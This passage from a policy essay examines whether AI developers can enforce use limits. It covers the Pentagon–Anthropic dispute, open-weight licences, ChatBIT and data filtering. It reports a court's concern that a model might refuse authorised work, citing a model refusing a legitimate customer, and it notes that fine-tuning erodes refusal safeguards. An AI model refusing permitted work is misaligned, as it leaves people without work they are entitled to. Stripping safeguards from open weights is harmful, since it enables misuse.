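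In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also raised the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

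The majority had a point about the model itself. Anthropic could not access an installed copy of Claude, but the copy keeps the behavior it learned in training, and the CDC's experience shows that a model can refuse a legitimate customer. The sabotage argument is weaker, because the department tests each new model before using it and Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat.

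The Washington case was still ongoing in November 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it up, because that court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome, and officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

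The Pentagon could have agreed to Anthropic's wording and then violated it with little chance of being detected. It fought over the wording instead, probably because its lawyers and officers expected to have to follow it. This suggests that a promise about use can constrain a buyer that takes contracts seriously, even when nobody can check, although the Bucy panel dismissed such promises because they did not guarantee anything.

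### Can a developer police a paying customer?

The Bucy panel doubted that sellers would report their own customers, and developers have the same conflict of interest. The conflict is weak when a customer pays $20 a month, because banning that person costs the developer almost nothing and leaving a criminal on the service could cause a scandal. It is stronger with a large business customer or a reseller with thousands of users, which brings in far more revenue. Legitimate use is also harder to separate from misuse in such a customer's traffic.

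Some rules also serve the developer's own interests. A laboratory that copies Claude through fraudulent accounts is a competitor as well as a paying customer, so Anthropic has a strong reason to look for it. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants without telling them harms the applicants but not the developer. Developers probably look much harder for the first kind of violation than the second, but they don't publish enough to confirm this.

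The Pentagon dispute is evidence that a developer may give up a great deal of money to keep a rule. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million and says the supply-risk designation has cost it billions in lost business. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other developers may respond to the case by writing looser terms for their powerful customers.

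Hosted models do only a little better than pumps on the first of the four tests, which is telling a false declaration from a true one. Most users never declare a purpose, and a false one may take only a plausible sentence. Unlike a pump seller, though, the developer can compare the stated purpose with the requests that follow.

Hosting helps a developer most in seeing how its model was used. The developer has a record of the work itself, which export inspectors never had. That record does not show what users do with answers they copy elsewhere, and there is no record when a customer like the Pentagon runs the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

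A developer can also stop a use faster than earlier suppliers could, because it can close an account in seconds without asking a foreign government. It cannot take back the answers its model has already given. Banned users can also try to return under other names, so closing accounts quickly helps less against an organised group with thousands of accounts than against one person with a credit card.

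The fourth test is whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break. The Pentagon still faced some limits, because OpenAI's policy forbids mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgement over the use of force. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the OpenAI agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Users with fewer options than the Pentagon can still try another company's model or download one that no company monitors.

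## Do use restrictions bind once a model can be downloaded?

An open-weight model is a file of numbers, the parameters that its developer set during training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. One data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the model, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. The same chip can also adapt the model with some further training.

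A user who runs the model this way sends nothing to Meta. Developers of hosted models can read requests and close accounts, but Meta can do neither when people run their own copies of Muse Glimmer. As with the encryption program PGP, it cannot recall the copies either. A pump's supplier can withhold spare parts, but a file never needs any.

Once a model can be downloaded, the developer can restrict its use only through the licence, which sets the terms on which people may use it. To enforce those terms, the developer has to find out about a forbidden use, identify the user and win a lawsuit.

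### What the licences forbid

The best-known restrictions are those on Llama, Meta's family of models, first published in 2023. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow a separate use policy and keep a licence notice with every copy they pass on. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans military use, espionage, weapons development, malicious code and fraud. It also bans some ordinary work, such as operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, and forbids users to remove the model's safety measures. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, so it depends on other people to notice them.

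Other developers use Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which let people share a model freely but forbid a list of harmful uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that builds such licences from 25 standard clauses, ten of them compulsory. People created 308 licences with it in 14 months. They rarely added the clauses about uses that risk death or injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

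Leading Chinese developers have mostly moved towards fewer use restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with a list of forbidden uses, then released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that allows almost any use. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence.

| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Long list, including military use |
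| BLOOM (BigScience) | RAIL | List of harmful uses |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek's own | List of forbidden uses |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; a separate policy on Alibaba's site |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |

The table includes Muse Glimmer because it shows Meta moving the same way. Meta wrote the best-known ban on military use but chose a licence without one for this new model. It also promised to publish the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

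### How many models carry limits, and how many copies keep them?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2 percent) came with a use policy, while 61.4 percent had permissive licences. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500, but Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's use policy because neither the licences nor the models' pages mention it. McDuff and colleagues looked at the whole site in 2025 and found use clauses on 12.1 percent of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence.

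Many of these models are adaptations of earlier ones, and their makers are supposed to pass on the original limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 adapted models with the models they came from and found that the licence had changed in 15 percent of the pairs, or about 48,000 cases. Most of the changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma, for example, most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms require everyone who passes the model on to include those terms.

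Programmers who build a model into an application rarely keep the model's use restrictions in the application's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from model to application, developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with use clauses kept that type of licence. Most of the others probably did nothing the use clauses forbid, and some programmers may have meant the permissive licence to cover only their new code. But developers usually have to include the original terms with the application, and if they don't, its users may never learn that any limits exist. American inspectors found the same problem at the Indian company that mistook its export conditions for terms of payment.

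### Could a developer win in court?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no developer had sought damages or a court order over its use terms. Developers had suspended some accounts, which is possible only with hosted models. A legal notice can sometimes be enough. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a free software project removed its modified versions of Llama after receiving one on Meta's behalf, though no court had decided whether Meta's terms were binding.

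Lawyers disagree about whether use restrictions are binding once a model can be downloaded. A traditional open-source software licence gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is generally illegal, so the author can permit it on certain conditions, and a user who breaks them loses that permission. This works only if copyright protects what is being licensed. Henderson and Lemley think that developers probably have no copyright in their model weights, because a training program sets them automatically and they work more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Chae and colleagues also think copyright is unlikely but point out that no court has settled the matter. If there is no copyright, a user doesn't need the permission that the licence offers.

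The developer could argue instead that the user broke a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama, adapts it and posts the result under the MIT licence. A missile engineer who downloads the student's version has agreed to nothing with Meta. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, so Alibaba would have trouble enforcing a policy that its own licence doesn't mention. That licence, Apache 2.0, also gives users broad rights without restricting what they use the model for.

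Federal copyright law may also override the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected the social media company X's attempt to use its terms of service against a firm that had copied public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought its claims would create a private copyright system alongside the one Congress had enacted. Other American courts are more willing to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to hold up better in court than bans on building competing models, because a ban on impersonation, for instance, protects people's privacy and not just the developer's control over copying.

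Developers have reasons not to test in court whether their use restrictions are binding. Many trained their models on web pages whose terms of use forbade it, and a ruling that such terms are binding could help the pages' owners sue them. Even a developer that won would struggle to show how much money it lost because a stranger used its free model for fraud.

Chae and colleagues want licences written specifically for open weights, with the use policy built in. This would fix the problem of notice, but developers still would not know how people were using the model. Henderson and Lemley would prefer lawmakers to ban harmful uses directly. Like national laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a ban would bind people who never agreed to a licence, including the missile engineer who never saw Meta's terms. California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on licences, requiring them to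 include certain responsible-use terms, and Henderson and Lemley warn against assuming that such terms work before a court has tested them.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the leadership of the Chinese army, published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use built on Llama, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report reprinted in Dawn. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military conversations. The researchers did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for.

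Meta responded that military use violated its terms. It could do little else, because a lawsuit against Chinese military institutes would have been unlikely to succeed and could not have taken the model back. Outsiders learned of the violation only because the researchers named Llama in a published paper, and they would probably not have found out about a laboratory that did not disclose its use.

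The ban did affect users who wanted to obey it. In practice, it restricted the military users Meta was willing to supply more than those it was not. In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would make Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still invites researchers, government agencies and the agencies' partners to write in if the policy forbids what they want to do. American agencies needed an exception because their lawyers could be expected to read the licence, but the Chinese researchers used the model without one.

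It is less clear what the Chinese army gained. A paper about a chatbot is not evidence that soldiers used it, and a 13-billion-parameter model was small even in 2024.

### Weights as an export

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights through export law, which carries penalties that a private company cannot impose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models to any destination. Officials would have considered the country, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. They feared that such models could support powerful cyberattacks and help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction.

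The rule covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. An export licence can work for these models because someone still controls who gets the weights. Once a developer has published them, there is no shipment for a licensing officer to stop. The rule also restricted exports mainly by capability and destination, so it was closer to a list-based control than to an end-use restriction. It could have made theft or careless storage abroad less likely, but it would not have stopped the ChatBIT researchers from downloading Llama.

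The control on weights lapsed with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally removed it in November 2026, in the same rule that limited Chinese companies' use of rented chips.

Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia signed an open letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to ZURB's *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due*. They wrote it after the White House accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The signatories have commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run these models.

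### Who still has a reason to comply?

Use restrictions may still constrain a large company, which has a reputation, lawyers and products that outsiders can examine. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built a product on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 without saying so. An independent developer found the connection within hours, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, and Cursor's co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership, so this was not a proven violation. The licence required only credit in large-scale commercial use, and credit is much easier for outsiders to check than purpose. Still, a bank that used Llama to cheat its customers would run a similar risk of exposure, along with lawsuits from the customers, while a fraudster with a rented server would not.

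A user who dislikes one developer's terms can also choose another developer's model. In the test results that Hugging Face published with Muse Glimmer, a Qwen model of similar size did better on several programming and computer-use measures. A Chinese military laboratory could today use Qwen or DeepSeek R1 without breaking any licence, and would probably get a better chatbot than ChatBIT. Supercomputer buyers in the 1990s had to assemble parts to get around American controls, but a user who wants an unrestricted model only has to download a different one from the same website.

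### Leaving the danger out

Developers can't control a model after publishing it, so some try to limit its abilities beforehand. Training it to refuse dangerous requests gives weak protection, because the knowledge is still in the model and a user can train it further. Researchers have devised defences meant to make refusals survive such training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, found that such defences erode as training continues. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to prevent harmful changes to open weights, though some methods made them more expensive.

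Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard, because the model never learns it. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also held up against further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological weapons, over ten times more than earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

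These were small models. Filtering is also more likely to hinder an amateur than a state weapons programme, which has its own data and experts. It returns to the Bucy panel's criterion of intrinsic utility, because the developer decides what the model can do instead of relying on users' promises.

The method suits knowledge that few people need for honest work. A developer can't remove the ability to break into computers without also removing much of the ability to program, and a model that can write a polite business email can write a fraudulent one. The method also denies some honest users, such as vaccine researchers, knowledge they need. The developer of a hosted model can loosen its filters for a vaccine laboratory it has vetted, but everyone who downloads a filtered model gets the same gaps in its knowledge.
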